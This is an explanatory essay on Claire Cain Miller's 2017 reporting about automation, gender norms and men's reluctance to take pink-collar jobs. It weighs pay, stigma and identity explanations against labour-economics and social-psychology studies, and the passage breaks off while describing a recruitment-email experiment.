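# Claire Cain Miller on automation, gender norms and men's reluctance to take "pink-collar" jobs

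## What Miller argued in 2017, and why then

Claire Cain Miller is a New York Times correspondent who writes about gender, families and work for The Upshot, the paper's site for policy and economic analysis. She joined the paper in 2008, according to Key Step Media's *Claire Cain Miller*, and in 2018 she was on a team that won a Pulitzer Prize for reporting on workplace sexual harassment. Before The Upshot, she covered technology companies, a beat that included Google, e-commerce and start-ups, according to WPR's *Claire Cain Miller*.

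On January 4, 2017, The Upshot published Miller's article "Why Men Don't Want the Jobs Done Mostly by Women". She examined why American men were mostly not taking the new jobs in health care as the factory work that had employed them disappeared. This account relies on published reports of the article, most of them from the weeks after it appeared.

A pink-collar job is a job in care, service or office support that women mostly hold, such as nurse, health aide or secretary. Dunne (2017), in *Pink Collar Jobs And Baby Cafes*, introduced a radio interview with Miller by giving teaching, nursing and waitressing as examples, and added that these jobs pay less than men typically see in manufacturing. Occupational segregation is the wider tendency of men and women to work in different occupations. One possible cause is gender norms, which are shared expectations about what men or women should do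 that people enforce through approval or disapproval. Another is that men and women may prefer different tasks. Gelblum (2020), in *Preferences for Job Tasks And Gender Gaps in the Labor Market*, asked workers to choose between hypothetical jobs that differed only in pay and in the time spent on a task more typical of one sex, and concluded that differences in how people value the tasks help explain who does which job. Norms may shape those preferences, so the two causes are hard to separate.

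### Factory jobs, trade and robots

The article came out sixteen days before Donald Trump took office. Trump had promised voters the return of factory jobs and had blamed trade and offshoring for their loss. Betsey Stevenson, an economist at the University of Michigan, pointed out in a column excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Manly Men Need to Do More Girly Jobs* that nearly half of private-sector jobs in the 1940s and 1950s were in producing goods, compared with fewer than one in six by the time she wrote. Economists disputed the cause of this long decline, and whether Trump could keep his promise depended on the answer. A tariff might bring back work that had moved to China, but it would do little for a welder replaced by a machine.

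Miller had already argued that automation was eliminating more jobs over the long term than trade with China. Her article "The Long-Term Jobs Killer Is Not China. It's Automation" is dated December 21, 2016, in an excerpt reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation (2016). In a passage that Gerd Leonhard (2017) reproduced in *The Long-Term Jobs Killer is Automation*, she acknowledged that trade with China had eliminated a net 2 million to 2.4 million jobs in the 2000s, citing research by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and other economists. But Autor told her that automation had mattered far more over time and would have eliminated those jobs anyway. American steel output, for example, stayed roughly level between 1962 and 2005 while the industry shed about 75 percent of its workers, some 400,000 people, according to a paper that The Journalist's Resource summarizes.

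Three months later, in March 2017, she returned to the subject with "Evidence That Robots Are Winning the Race for American Jobs", about new work by Acemoglu and his fellow economist Pascual Restrepo, the final version of which is *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020). They counted only industrial robots, meaning reprogrammable machines that can weld, paint, assemble or pack without a human operator. They compared commuting zones, which are local labor markets, across the United States. A zone had high exposure to robots if many of its people had worked, before the robots arrived, in industries that later adopted a lot of them. To screen out purely American causes, they used the pace of adoption in European countries that were ahead of the United States.

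Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate the effect of one additional robot per thousand workers, about what the United States added between 1993 and 2007. In a commuting zone, that increase lowered the share of the population in work by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77 percent, relative to a zone with no exposure. The employment loss was about six jobs per robot. The national effect is smaller because robots in one place make goods cheaper everywhere else and raise profits that households across the country share. After accounting for this, they estimate that the national employment share fell by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. That employment loss equals 3.3 jobs per robot, or about 400,000 jobs in all. The passage from Miller's article in Slashdot's *Evidence That Robots Are Winning the Race for American Jobs* gives the local figure, "up to six workers". The national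 figure is more relevant to how many jobs the country lost, though the economists warn that it requires more assumptions.

The same increase in robots lowered the local employment share by 0.57 percentage points for men and 0.34 for women, and the losses fell mainly on machinists, assemblers, material handlers and welders.

The economist Dean Baker objected to how Miller used this. She had written that automation was "the bigger long-term threat to blue-collar jobs", ahead of trade and offshoring. Baker replied that manufacturing had lost 3.4 million jobs between December 2000 and December 2007, and that the trade deficit, which reached nearly 6 percent of GDP in those years, was almost certainly the larger cause. His best argument is that if machines had suddenly begun to replace workers faster, output per worker should have risen faster too, but its growth in manufacturing had slowed to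 less than 1.2 percent a year over the previous decade. Between 1970 and 2000, productivity had grown substantially with very little loss of factory jobs, because output grew as well. The Economic Policy Institute went further and complained that the media had mischaracterized the robot paper. It blamed deliberate policy, including policy on globalization and collective bargaining, rather than technology for weak job and wage growth.

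In their footnotes, Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that the rise in Chinese imports lowered local employment by about one percentage point, two and a half times the effect of robots, which supports Baker's argument. But robots are only one kind of automation, and Miller and Autor were talking about decades while Baker was talking about seven years, so the two sides can both be right. The political scientist Jeff Colgan, in a remark that the Watson Institute (2017) reposted, thought that automation and trade with China had worked together.

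Most of Miller's January argument holds whether automation or trade eliminated the jobs, because the men who lost them still need work. The argument is weaker if the old jobs could come back. Baker estimated that cutting the trade deficit by two percentage points of GDP would add about 2.7 million manufacturing jobs. Anyone who accepts that estimate has less reason to ask welders to become health aides.

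### The argument, step by step

Others had already suggested that men take pink-collar jobs, and the suggestion had caused offense. According to the journalist Livia Gershon, Susan Chira reported in the Times in October 2016 that some policy researchers thought men in declining industries must resign themselves to pink-collar work. After the election, the law professor Joan C. Williams answered that elite men were not flooding into such work either, and that recommending it to the white working class "just fuels class anger". A December post at Econlib (2016) argued before Miller did that automation, which had once sent farmers into factories, was now sending factory workers toward service jobs traditionally seen as women's work.

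Miller's version concerns displaced workers, people whose jobs have gone because of automation, trade or a plant closure. It runs as follows:

1. The jobs that are shrinking are mostly men's.
2. The jobs that are growing are mostly women's.
3. Displaced men are not moving from the one group to the other.
4. Low pay, different skills and ideas of masculinity hold them back.
5. Gender norms, and the value that a society places on care work, are therefore matters of economic policy.

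The projections of shrinking and growing jobs came from the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics, which forecasts employment in 819 occupations a decade ahead. It projected that from 2014 to 2024 health care would add 2.3 million jobs, about one in four new jobs, while production work would lose 282,100. Her Campus' *Men Don't Want to Do Women's Work* and VICE's *Why Many Men Would Rather Be Unemployed Than Do Women's Work* both cite the two occupations with the steepest projected declines: locomotive firers, who assist train drivers, and people who install and repair electronics in vehicles. Men dominate both occupations. Her Campus' examples of growing occupations include caregivers, therapists and nurse practitioners, which are all more than 80 percent female.

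| Occupation | Jobs, 2014 | Projected change by 2024 | Median pay, 2014 | Typical education for entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotive firers | 1,700 | −1,200 (−69.9%) | $46,740 | High school |
| Vehicle electronics installers and repairers | 11,500 | −5,800 (−50.0%) | $31,020 | Certificate after high school |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,760,300 | −148,700 (−8.4%) | $36,430 | Some college |
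| Executive secretaries and assistants | 776,600 | −44,600 (−5.7%) | $51,270 | High school |
| Construction laborers | 1,159,100 | +147,400 (+12.7%) | $31,090 | None |
| Personal care aides | 1,768,400 | +458,100 (+25.9%) | $20,440 | None |
| Home health aides | 913,500 | +348,400 (+38.1%) | $21,380 | None |
| Occupational therapy assistants | 33,000 | +14,100 (+42.7%) | $56,950 | Associate's degree |
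| Nurse practitioners | 126,900 | +44,700 (+35.2%) | $95,350 | Master's degree |

Men in factories were losing jobs, but it is misleading to say that shrinking jobs in general were men's, as the percentage declines might suggest. The two occupations with the steepest percentage declines together stood to lose about 7,000 jobs in ten years. Bookkeeping clerks, most of them women, stood to lose more than twenty times as many, a loss more than half the size of that projected for all production work. Of the fifteen occupations with the largest projected losses, eight were in office and administrative support. Econlife (2017), discussing Miller's column, noted that the country had far fewer secretaries as well as fewer factory workers, but only the factory workers made headlines.

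The claim about growth holds up better. Stevenson told Solman (2017), in *Why aren't 'manly' men taking 'girly' jobs?*, that over twenty years the country had lost 5 million manufacturing jobs and gained 9 million in education and health services, where three in four workers were women. But men had other options. The Bureau expected construction and extraction to add 659,000 jobs, at a median wage of $41,380, well above the $35,540 for all workers. It expected installation and repair to add another 365,500 at slightly better pay. Given these prospects, a displaced machinist who held out for construction work may have been acting reasonably.

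PHI discussed Miller's article nine days after it appeared, in *Men Avoid Direct Care Jobs, Compounding Workforce Shortage* (2017). PHI studies and campaigns for direct-care workers, the aides and nursing assistants who look after old and disabled people. It reported that women held about 90 percent of these jobs, and that their share had barely changed in a decade, despite a major recession and steep losses in manufacturing. If many displaced men had moved into growing jobs like these, women's share should have fallen.

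Some men did take these jobs, and they were disproportionately not white. The Society Pages' *Minority Men doing "Women's Work"* (2017) sets Miller's article beside a study by the sociologists Jill Yavorsky, Philip Cohen and Yue Qian, who used census survey data from 2010 to 2012 on working men aged 25 to 54. Every group of minority men was more likely than white men to work in a female-dominated job, and black men were the most likely. Differences in education did not explain the result, except among Asian men with advanced degrees. The study cannot establish whether these men valued the work more or whether discrimination had kept them out of male-dominated jobs. Miller herself reported a similar pattern in March 2017. According to a summary by the blogger lindaoppenheim (2018), the research she described showed that black, Hispanic, immigrant, poor and less educated men were moving into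 lower-status jobs that women had mostly done. The reluctance in the January headline was stronger among some men than others, and perhaps strongest among those who could still hope for better work.

Her December article had included a man who moved into service work. Robert Stilwell, 35, of Evansville, Indiana, had worked in factories until a machine took over his job, and then became a convenience store cashier for much less money. He had not finished high school.

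The unemployment rate is little help here. VICE reported that it was 4.4 percent for men and 4.3 percent for women that January, which is hardly a crisis of male joblessness. But Refinery29's *Why Men Are Steering Clear Of Nursing & Other "Pink-Collar Jobs"* stated that one-fifth of American men were unemployed. Both figures can't be true under the same definition. The larger one probably includes men who had stopped looking for work, whom the official rate excludes. Those are the men whose behavior most needs explaining in an argument about refusing jobs.

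### What held the men back

The best-known person Miller interviewed was Tracy Dawson, a 53-year-old unemployed welder who had lost several jobs to new technology. "I ain't gonna be a nurse; I don't have the tolerance for people," he told her, as quoted by Her Campus. He also said he had always seen women in nursing and health care, and thought of the work as "more of a woman's touch". The first reason is about his temperament, while the second is a gender norm. He was also living on disability insurance for rheumatoid arthritis, though he did not give that as a reason. Stevenson told Solman that a home health aide's work involves lifting, moving and restraining people, which Dawson's arthritis might have prevented whatever he thought of nursing. His case therefore illustrates how a man might express the norm, but it is much weaker evidence of how many jobs the norm keeps empty.

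Andrew Cherlin, a sociologist at Johns Hopkins University, made the general claim about masculinity, telling Miller that "traditional masculinity is standing in the way of working-class men's employment." He called this "cultural lag", meaning that ideas of what a man should be had not caught up with the jobs on offer. The phrase implies that the ideas will eventually catch up, which might be wrong. Lawrence Katz, an economist at Harvard, called the obstacle an "identity mismatch" rather than a lack of skill.

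Women can hold these expectations too. American Nurse's *Men won't take 'female' jobs, Why?* reports the sociologist Ofer Sharone's findings, drawing on a Times analysis that it does not name. Some of the unemployed men he studied would have considered lower-paid work in typically feminine fields, but their wives urged them to keep looking. The expectation is a norm in the strict sense because disapproval backs it. Sharone's men were white-collar professionals, though, and a welder's household with no savings might decide differently.

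In the Bureau's figures, eleven of the fifteen fastest-growing occupations required some education after high school, and all eleven paid more than the national median. The other four required a high school diploma or less, and all four paid below the median. A displaced factory worker could therefore become a home health aide almost at once, for about a third less than the median production wage, or spend years qualifying for something better. The low pay and long training can explain why these options look unattractive without any appeal to masculinity, and economists and sociologists disagree about how much of men's reluctance remains after accounting for pay.

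Miller's own claims are more restrained than the retellings suggest. PHI quotes her description of the jobs themselves, in which she says that women's jobs, especially caregiving, "have always had lower pay and lower status". The explanation of men's reluctance comes from Cherlin and Katz, although her headline, which says men "Don't Want" the jobs, leans toward their view. VICE and Her Campus reported her article as claiming that men would rather not work at all, but neither quotes her saying so.

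The published reports give the least direct support to the step to economic policy, which follows from the other four. If expectations about men keep workers out of growing jobs, those expectations affect employment as surely as a shortage of training places does. This still leaves open what a government or an employer should change. Cherlin's remark suggests that men should change, while Williams, who had objected sharply to lecturing them, wanted to change the jobs. "Pink-collar jobs are crap jobs for anyone," she told the Times, as quoted in American Nurse, and she wanted them reinvented so that neither men nor women would be unhappy in them.

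## Is it the pay or the stigma?

Low pay is enough to explain why many displaced men turn down the worst-paid pink-collar jobs. But men also lose some interest in a job when researchers describe it as feminine and change nothing else about it. This effect is modest among unemployed men, the group it matters most for, and it has more than one possible cause.

Writers on this subject often mix up four explanations. The first is low pay. The second is devaluation, the claim that society pays and respects work less because women do it. The third is stigma, the disapproval a man expects from other people if he takes the job. The fourth is identity mismatch, Katz's term for a worker's refusal of an available job because it conflicts with his sense of who he is. When the welder Tracy Dawson told Miller that nursing needed a woman's touch, he may have been thinking of what his friends would say,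 or only of how he saw himself.

| Explanation | Why the man refuses | What to expect if it is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Low pay | He can earn more elsewhere, or hopes to | At equal pay, men like "feminine" jobs as much as others, and well-paid ones attract plenty of men |
| Devaluation | The pay and respect are low because women do the work | People set a lower wage for the same job when they think women mostly do it |
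| Stigma | Others would think less of him | Interest falls even at equal pay, especially if others would find out, and people do rate such men lower |
| Identity mismatch | The work conflicts with how he sees himself | Interest falls even at equal pay and in private, especially among men to whom being a man matters a lot |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Devaluation and low pay, for example, are compatible because devaluation is an account of why the pay is low.

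### Low pay, and why it is low

Low-paid aides make up most of the fastest-growing health occupations. About 70 percent of the jobs that the Labor Department expected in those occupations paid a median of less than $26,000 in 2016, according to a report quoted in Simple Justice's *Idle Hands And The Pink Solution* (2017). The blog's author scorned the idea that only sexism kept factory workers from such jobs. That seems fair, since a woman who had earned a machinist's wage might refuse them too.

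Nursing is harder to explain this way. In *Unemployment pushes more men to take on female-dominated jobs*, the sociologists Jill Yavorsky and Janette Dill (2020) point out that nursing can offer high wages, good benefits and stability, yet only about 13 percent of nurses are men. The long training may rule it out for a 50-year-old with a mortgage, but it does not explain why so few young men choose nursing as a first career.

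Stevenson, the Michigan economist, told Solman that education and health jobs may start below manufacturing pay but offer more room for raises and promotion. She thought men found the low starting pay "somewhat insulting", which suggests that they care about more than money. Joan C. Williams develops this point in "Why Don't Working-Class Men Just Take 'Pink-Collar' Jobs?", a chapter of her book *White Working Class*. She argues that dignity matters a great deal to working-class men and that being the breadwinner is a big part of it, because many men of all classes still measure masculinity by the size of a paycheck.

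If Williams is right, a job seems unmanly partly because its wage cannot support a family, so a researcher who controls for pay also removes some of the effect of masculinity. Her argument is a good reason not to treat every refusal as contempt for women's work. It also implies that men should mind a feminine job much less when it pays as much as a masculine one, though the experiments described below suggest that some reluctance remains.

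Two recent experiments support the devaluation explanation. Occupations with more women pay less on average, but that could be because the jobs differ in other ways. So in *Occupational gender composition is related to occupational wages*, Catherine Taylor and colleagues showed people the same occupation with different percentages of women and asked what it should pay. They used management consulting because it is fairly gender-neutral, according to WIA Report's *Why Are Women-Dominated Occupations Valued Less Than Other Jobs?* People suggested lower pay when most of the workers were women than when the mix was even or most were men.

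Hart (2026), in *Are Occupations Associated With Women Devalued?*, separated two things that usually go together: whether women hold most of the jobs in an occupation, and whether the work calls for "communal" traits, such as caring for others, or "agentic" ones, such as assertiveness. Each by itself made only a modest difference to how much Americans valued an occupation. But Americans clearly put a lower value on an occupation that was feminine in both respects, as most care jobs are, than on one that was masculine in both.

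These survey answers reflect what people think a job is worth, and employers may set wages differently. But they imply that a man who refuses a care job only because of its pay may be responding to a gender norm he doesn't hold himself.

### The same job with a different label

Suh, Apfelbaum and Norton (2025) held pay constant to test whether anything else makes men reluctant to take pink-collar jobs. Their article, *How Psychological Barriers Constrain Men's Interest in Gender-Atypical Jobs*, reports five studies. Eileen Suh's doctoral dissertation, *How men's responses to gender-atypical jobs entrench occupational segregation* (2024), describes these and one more in detail. Suh took the question partly from Miller, and the dissertation cites "Miller 2017" for the point that economic factors cannot explain why unemployed men avoid well-paid health care jobs.

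In the main experiments, participants filled out what looked like an ordinary career questionnaire, rating how much 25 job characteristics mattered to them. They then received made-up results. All were told that certain jobs suited them, but they were randomly assigned to see those jobs described as either masculine or feminine. They then rated their interest from 1 to 7. In the first study, Suh instead reanalyzed an existing survey of Swedish students about real college majors.

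| Study in the dissertation | Participants | What they rated | Men: masculine / feminine | Women: masculine / feminine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,327 Swedish high school students | Real college majors | 3.74 / 1.66 | 4.62 / 4.64 |
| 2 | 435 undergraduates | Unnamed job | 4.98 / 3.80 | 5.14 / 5.17 |
| 3 | 824 unemployed job seekers | Unnamed job of average quality | 5.77 / 5.34 | 5.66 / 5.88 |
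| 4 | 838 US adults | Real job titles | 4.18 / 2.95 | 2.98 / 3.44 |
| 5 | 404 undergraduates | New occupation with either label | 3.88 / 3.38 | 3.98 / 4.09 |

Study 3 is closest to Miller's subject. All the participants were looking for work, and half had been unemployed for 27 weeks or more. Suh told them that the job's quality, including its salary, was about average for its industry. They believed this, rating the quality of the feminine job at 4.89 and the masculine one at 4.87. Men were still 0.43 points less interested in the feminine job. The small difference among women was not statistically significant.

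This is good evidence that pay doesn't fully explain men's reluctance, but the unemployed men still found the feminine job appealing on the whole, rating it 5.34 out of 7. The undergraduates in Study 2 showed a gap almost three times as large. Perhaps they were freer to be choosy, or perhaps some of them assumed that a feminine job would pay less, since Suh had not yet told participants anything about job quality. The job seekers were 25 years old on average, so the results may not apply to a laid-off welder of 53.

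Study 4 used real occupations. Participants learned that they were a great fit for one of two jobs associated with women (flight attendant or executive secretary) or one of two associated with men (aircraft technician or computer systems administrator), and saw information on pay and job growth meant to rule out an economic explanation. The gap among men grew to 1.23 points. But people know what these jobs involve, and a man might prefer repairing aircraft to serving passengers whatever anyone thinks of him. Study 5 avoided this problem by presenting the same unfamiliar occupation, such as AI ethicist, as either masculine or feminine. Men's interest was half a point lower when the job was presented as feminine. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), although men did react significantly differently from women. The Swedish survey is the weakest of the five. Women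 in it were more interested than men in engineering and programming, which is odd because about three-quarters of the students in those majors are men.

Suh also examined why the label mattered. In Study 3, men gave the feminine job a lower social status and felt less comfortable telling family and friends that it suited them. Discomfort accounted statistically for about 0.12 points of the 0.43-point gap and status for about 0.06, which leaves more than half unexplained. Identity mismatch may account for some of the rest, because the men who identified most strongly as men reacted most to the label. In Studies 4 and 5, perceived status again helped explain men's lower interest, but worry about seeming unmanly to others did not. The evidence for stigma in the narrow sense is therefore patchier than the evidence that men see feminine work as less respected, which is closer to devaluation.

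The columnist Megan McArdle disliked the idea of identity mismatch. Katz had told the Times that "people have backward views of what their identity is". In *Some Blue-Collar Workers Shouldn't Do Pink Jobs* (2017), McArdle replied that Katz would surely find it hard to give up economics to change elderly patients' diapers, and that nobody would call his reluctance backward. She argued that people spend years building a professional identity, and that starting again at the bottom of a new field is no easier for a machinist than for a professor.

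She is right that a man may fear losing his identity as a machinist rather than as a man, and that fear could keep him out of many masculine jobs too. But it cannot explain Suh's results, because the labels were randomly assigned, so men attached to an old trade were equally likely to see either one.

McArdle also suspected that fewer men than women have the aptitude and patience for intimate care, and pointed to sex differences in toy preferences among small children and even rhesus monkeys. The economist Arnold Kling made a similar argument about agreeableness, a personality trait on which he supposed men tend to score lower. He wrote that agreeableness was no drawback, and often a plus, for women who moved into offices, but that a factory worker who becomes a home health aide needs a lot of it.

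*Gendered skills and unemployed men's resistance to "women's work"* (Yavorsky, Ruggs and Dill, 2021), a survey experiment with 441 unemployed men, offers some support for this. Having more female colleagues did not deter these men, but they balked at work that called for feminine skills, even if refusing it meant staying unemployed longer. So the tasks seem to put men off more than the female colleagues do, which is consistent with both a lack of aptitude and a feeling that the work itself doesn't fit their identity. The men also believed that other men would be more likely than they were to pass up both kinds of job. They may have overestimated how much other men mind, or attributed to others a reluctance they did not want to admit.

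Aptitude probably explains part of the shortage of men in care work, but it cannot explain why men in Study 5 became less interested in an occupation when only its label changed.

### Norms that men inherit

Experiments like Suh's measure interest in imaginary job offers. In *Bound by Tradition* (2026), Natalie Irmert, an economist at Lund University, instead studied the jobs that children of immigrants in Europe actually hold. Two sons of immigrants in Sweden face the same wages and employers. But if one has Polish parents and the other Italian parents, they may have learned different ideas about nursing, because fewer than 5 percent of nurses in Poland are men, compared with about 20 percent in Italy.

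Irmert measured the norm by the share of women in each occupation in the parents' country. For each person, she listed every occupation they could have held, marked the actual one, and estimated how the probability of holding an occupation changed with that share. She compared people only within the same occupation and country of residence, so local pay, working hours and status could not produce the result. Her data came from a survey covering 39 European countries and from Swedish government records on about 200,000 people.

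Irmert found that men were 4 to 7 percent less likely to work in an occupation when the share of women in it was 10 percentage points higher in their parents' country. For women, the effect was about zero in the survey, and in Sweden they were slightly less likely to choose work that was typically female in their parents' country. The result for men held after she accounted for wages in the parents' country and the parents' own occupations. A general difference in temperament between the sexes cannot explain it either, because she compared men with other men. *Social Norms and Gendered Occupational Choices of Men and Women* (2022) describes a similar pattern in apprenticeship applications. Boys in regions with more traditional norms applied more often for typically male occupations, but girls there showed no corresponding preference for female ones.

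Irmert's effect is small. By her estimates, a man of Polish descent would be only about 6 to 10 percent less likely to become a nurse than a man of Italian descent in the same country, and those are percentages of an already low probability. In a direct comparison, the share of women in an occupation in the country where a man lived predicted his choice of occupation about twice as strongly as the share in his parents' country. Local conditions include both pay and norms, so her method probably misses much of the influence of norms that everyone in a country shares.

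She reports that the effect comes mainly from men without degrees, which would fit Miller's argument about factory workers. In the European survey, the estimate was 4.1 percent for these men and a statistically insignificant 1.8 percent for graduates. The contrast was weaker in Sweden, where the estimates were 8.2 percent for men without degrees and 5.7 percent for graduates, both significant.

Irmert also measured stigma directly in a survey experiment. About 2,000 people in Poland and Italy rated short profiles of men and women in various jobs. Polish respondents rated male nurses 0.14 standard deviations below female nurses on ambition, prestige and similar qualities, and 0.13 below on how well they fitted the job. They expected other Poles to be slightly harsher. In Italy, where male nurses are more common, the penalty was smaller and respondents did not expect it from others. So the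 stigma exists, at least in Poland, but it is mild, and a man who needs the income might well put up with it.

### What men do when they need work

Many men take pink-collar jobs despite the stigma. Yavorsky and Dill found that unemployed men were much more likely to switch to a job dominated by women. Those who switched earned about 4 percent more, on average, than before they were unemployed, and their new occupations had more prestige. Men who went into male-dominated or mixed occupations did no better than before, or did worse. These findings are evidence against the view that masculinity rules out such work.

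A typical displaced worker could not expect the 4 percent, though. Yavorsky and Dill suspect that some men accept a job of this kind only if it pays more or carries more prestige. If so, the average leaves out the worse offers that men declined. Employers may also have given better positions to men whose earlier experience they valued. The finding about unemployment applies "among men who make job transitions", so it is weak evidence about men who stayed unemployed or stopped looking.

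Brookings' *Why is blue-collar work still male-dominated?* puts the economic case more strongly. The article is mainly about why working-class women are stuck in poorly paid jobs, but it cites research by Joana Duran-Franch showing that American men who lost manufacturing work increasingly went into service and clerical occupations. "Economics can trump culture!" it concludes, because people change course when the rewards are large enough. That is probably true, but culture still has an effect if men need a larger reward to enter work associated with women. Service and clerical work is also a broad category, so men can enter it without taking direct care jobs, where women's share had barely changed in a decade.

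Some men want these jobs but do not get them. Yavorsky sent employers applications from fictitious men and women. In occupations dominated by women, according to The Society Pages, female applicants were 52 percent more likely than male applicants to get a callback for middle-class jobs and 21 percent more likely for working-class ones. Judging men's reluctance by how few of them work in nursing or office jobs therefore overstates it.

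Some men in occupations dominated by women get faster promotions and higher pay, a pattern known as the glass escalator. Low pay could still deter men who know about this, because they see the average starting wage when they apply, and the promotions come later, if at all. Yavorsky and Dill write that the advantage goes mainly to straight, white men, whereas black men were the most likely to take such jobs in Yavorsky's earlier research. The promotions also lead into management, so they may partly be a way for men to leave the hands-on work that carries the stigma.

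Men have to stay in female-dominated jobs to benefit from them, and many leave. The sociologist Margarita Torre followed the careers of American men from 1979 to 2006 and described the results for LSE. About eight in ten men in female-dominated occupations came from other kinds of work. When these newcomers, whom Torre calls "stopgappers", changed jobs, only a quarter stayed in the female-dominated field. They left at higher rates than women or the men already established there, especially from low-status jobs such as kitchen work and housekeeping.

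Torre attributes much of this to social pressure, which she believes is stronger in low-status work. But her job histories cannot show what the men were thinking, and low-status work also tends to be badly paid. *Working off the beaten path* (Irby, 2018), a summary of Torre's article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, lists both kinds of reason: others may label the men unmanly or gay, and male-dominated occupations are more plentiful and often offer better pay and more frequent promotion. A man who leaves a kitchen for a better-paid warehouse job may be escaping the stigma, but the pay alone would have been reason enough to leave.

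## What might bring men into these jobs

The cheapest proposed remedy is to rewrite the job advertisements. Miller reported on this idea less than three weeks after her article on pink-collar jobs, in a piece headlined online "Job Listings That Are Too 'Feminine' for Men". Other proposals are to show men other men who do the work, to raise the pay or prestige, and to present care as a masculine job. Researchers have tested several of these ideas in experiments, and some of the most popular did badly.

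### Rewriting the advertisement

Miller's source was Textio, a Seattle company that sells software for improving job listings. After reading her first article, Textio examined the wording of listings for the occupations in it. Textio's *How hiring language reinforces "pink collar" jobs* describes a database of 50 million listings, which the company uses to estimate whether a listing will attract mostly men or mostly women. Among the pink-collar jobs, home health aide had the most feminine listings, with words such as "sympathetic", "empathy" and "families". Listings for cartographers, 70 percent of whom are men, had the most masculine wording, such as "proven" and "superior". Quartz reported that listings with more feminine words attracted fewer male applicants.

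Textio suggested that health care employers borrow some of the masculine words. It also recommended neutral ones. According to HR Dive, Textio told the Times that a client got better results after replacing "rock star" with "extraordinary".

Miller discussed the analysis in a radio interview that Cortez-Neavel wrote up for Texas Standard. Her first article had relied mainly on Cherlin and Katz to explain men's reluctance, but here she gave her own explanation. "I do think it has a lot to do with stereotypes," she said. She doubted that employers meant to write sexist listings or that job seekers were looking for code words. But she thought men and women respond to different advertisements because people grow up with the idea that women should be caring and men tough. She also mentioned low pay, and said that pay tends to go up when men enter a field.

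Textio's figures can't show that the wording keeps men away. A listing for a home health aide mentions care and families because the job is caring for people and dealing with their families. A man who doesn't want to do that work will skip the listing however the employer phrases it. Employers may also be describing the workers they already have, in which case the shortage of men explains the wording.

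Textio's best example is its customer Expedia, where masculine phrases in a listing predicted that a man would get the job. But a manager who pictured a man in the job might have both written the listing that way and hired accordingly. *Coded Language That Repels Male Job Applicants* (Today's General Counsel, 2017) also reports Textio's claim that neutral listings fill jobs 14 days faster, which HR Dive misreported as 14 times faster. But employers who word their listings carefully may simply be better at hiring. Because Textio sells the remedy, independent evidence is worth seeking.

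In *Language in job advertisements and the reproduction of labor force gender*, Hu, Denier and colleagues used 28.6 million British advertisements from 2018 to 2023 to try to separate the effect of wording on the share of women in a job from the effect of that share on wording. They found that having more women in a line of work leads employers to use more feminine language, such as "caring" and "attentive". They also estimate that such language slightly reduces the share of women, the opposite of what Textio would predict. This second result is shaky because they used differences in the length of advertisements to isolate the effect of wording, which assumes that length has no other connection with how many women do a job. Employers probably write longer advertisements for some kinds of work than for others.

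An experiment avoids these problems because the researcher changes the wording of an advertisement and keeps the job the same. The best-known experiments are by the psychologists Danielle Gaucher, Justin Friesen and Aaron Kay, of Princeton, Waterloo and Duke. They wrote two versions of each advertisement. For example, a hospital looking for a nurse promised "superior medical treatment" in one version and care "sympathetic to the needs of our patients" in the other. In Duke's press release, *Employment ads perpetuate traditional gender roles, study finds* (2011), Friesen said that masculine wording had made jobs dominated by women more appealing to men.

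The results for men were weaker. In the main experiment on job appeal, 33 male students gave the masculine versions of the advertisements an average of 4.61 out of 7 and the feminine versions 4.22, across all types of job. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It was also not significant when the men ranked the advertisements, and a further sample of 37 men showed no effect. Still, the gap in the first sample was about as large as the women's, which was significant because there were nearly twice as many women. The experiments included too few men to settle whether men prefer the masculine versions.

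Gaucher and her colleagues also counted masculine and feminine words in about 4,100 real job advertisements. Those for male-dominated fields had more masculine words, but those for female-dominated fields did not have significantly more feminine ones. If that is typical, many pink-collar employers have little feminine wording to remove.

Larger studies have since found that gendered wording in job postings has almost no effect. In *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process*, Castilla and Rho analyzed 296,000 American job postings and the behavior of 487,000 job seekers. A typical increase in feminine wording raised the probability that a woman rather than a man would inquire by 0.3 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *Altering gendered language in job postings doesn't help attract more women*. Castilla and Rho then advertised a real part-time research assistant job. About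 1,500 people who clicked on the link saw a randomly assigned feminine, masculine or neutral description from a recruiter named Jennifer, a recruiter named John or an unnamed recruiter. Neither the wording nor the recruiter's name significantly affected whether women applied, and Castilla and Rho describe the overall effects as negligible.

A research assistant's job isn't care work, and a man might react more strongly to "sympathetic" in an advertisement for an aide. But if rewording had a large effect on who applies, a study of that size should have picked it up.

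### Showing men other men

On January 4, 2018, a year after her first article, Miller and Ruth Fremson published interviews with male nurses in the Pacific Northwest under a headline that called nursing "a Job of the Future for Men", according to KFF Health News' *Evolving Gender Roles, Shrinking Job Opportunities Are Helping Shift More Men*. Several of these men had made the move into pink-collar work that her first article said displaced men were not making. Glenn Fletcher had lost his job at a lumber mill during the financial crisis and become an operating room nurse. David Baca, a former handyman, liked nursing because nobody could outsource or automate it.

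Becker's Hospital Review's *10 quotes from male nurses on the professional stigma they face* includes the best case for role models. Peter Stach's mother was a nurse, but he had never considered becoming one until he talked to a man who had left ambulance work for nursing, "and something just clicked". Fletcher noticed the opposite signal at work, where the call lights all had pictures of women.

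Men's share of nurses had grown from 2 percent in the 1960s to 13 percent, according to Advisory Board's *How being a male nurse became so stigmatized* (2018). The reason seems partly economic. A working paper that Miller and Fremson drew on, based on census data for men who turned 18 between 1973 and 2013, linked the growth to other jobs being lost to automation, trade and the housing crisis. "It's not a flood, but it's a change," said the economist Abigail Wozniak. Surveys also linked the growth to more progressive attitudes about gender. Miller and Fremson interviewed men who had chosen nursing, so their article doesn't show how many others ignored similar encouragement.

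Employers have acted on the idea anyway. Pictures of male nurses were a central part of the largest recruitment drive in the history of Britain's National Health Service. The economist Alexia Delfino tested whether such pictures work. Delfino (2021), in *Breaking Gender Barriers*, describes a field experiment with an organization that recruits social workers across the UK for a two-year program of paid training on the job. In 2017, 5,417 people, 1,013 of them men, registered an interest and received an email inviting them to apply. Delfino randomly varied two things in the email:

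- a photograph of a current worker, who was either a man or a woman, with a short message in which the worker mentioned having once been an applicant too;
- a statement that either 66 percent or 89 percent of an earlier group had received "commendable or excellent" feedback on their work with families.

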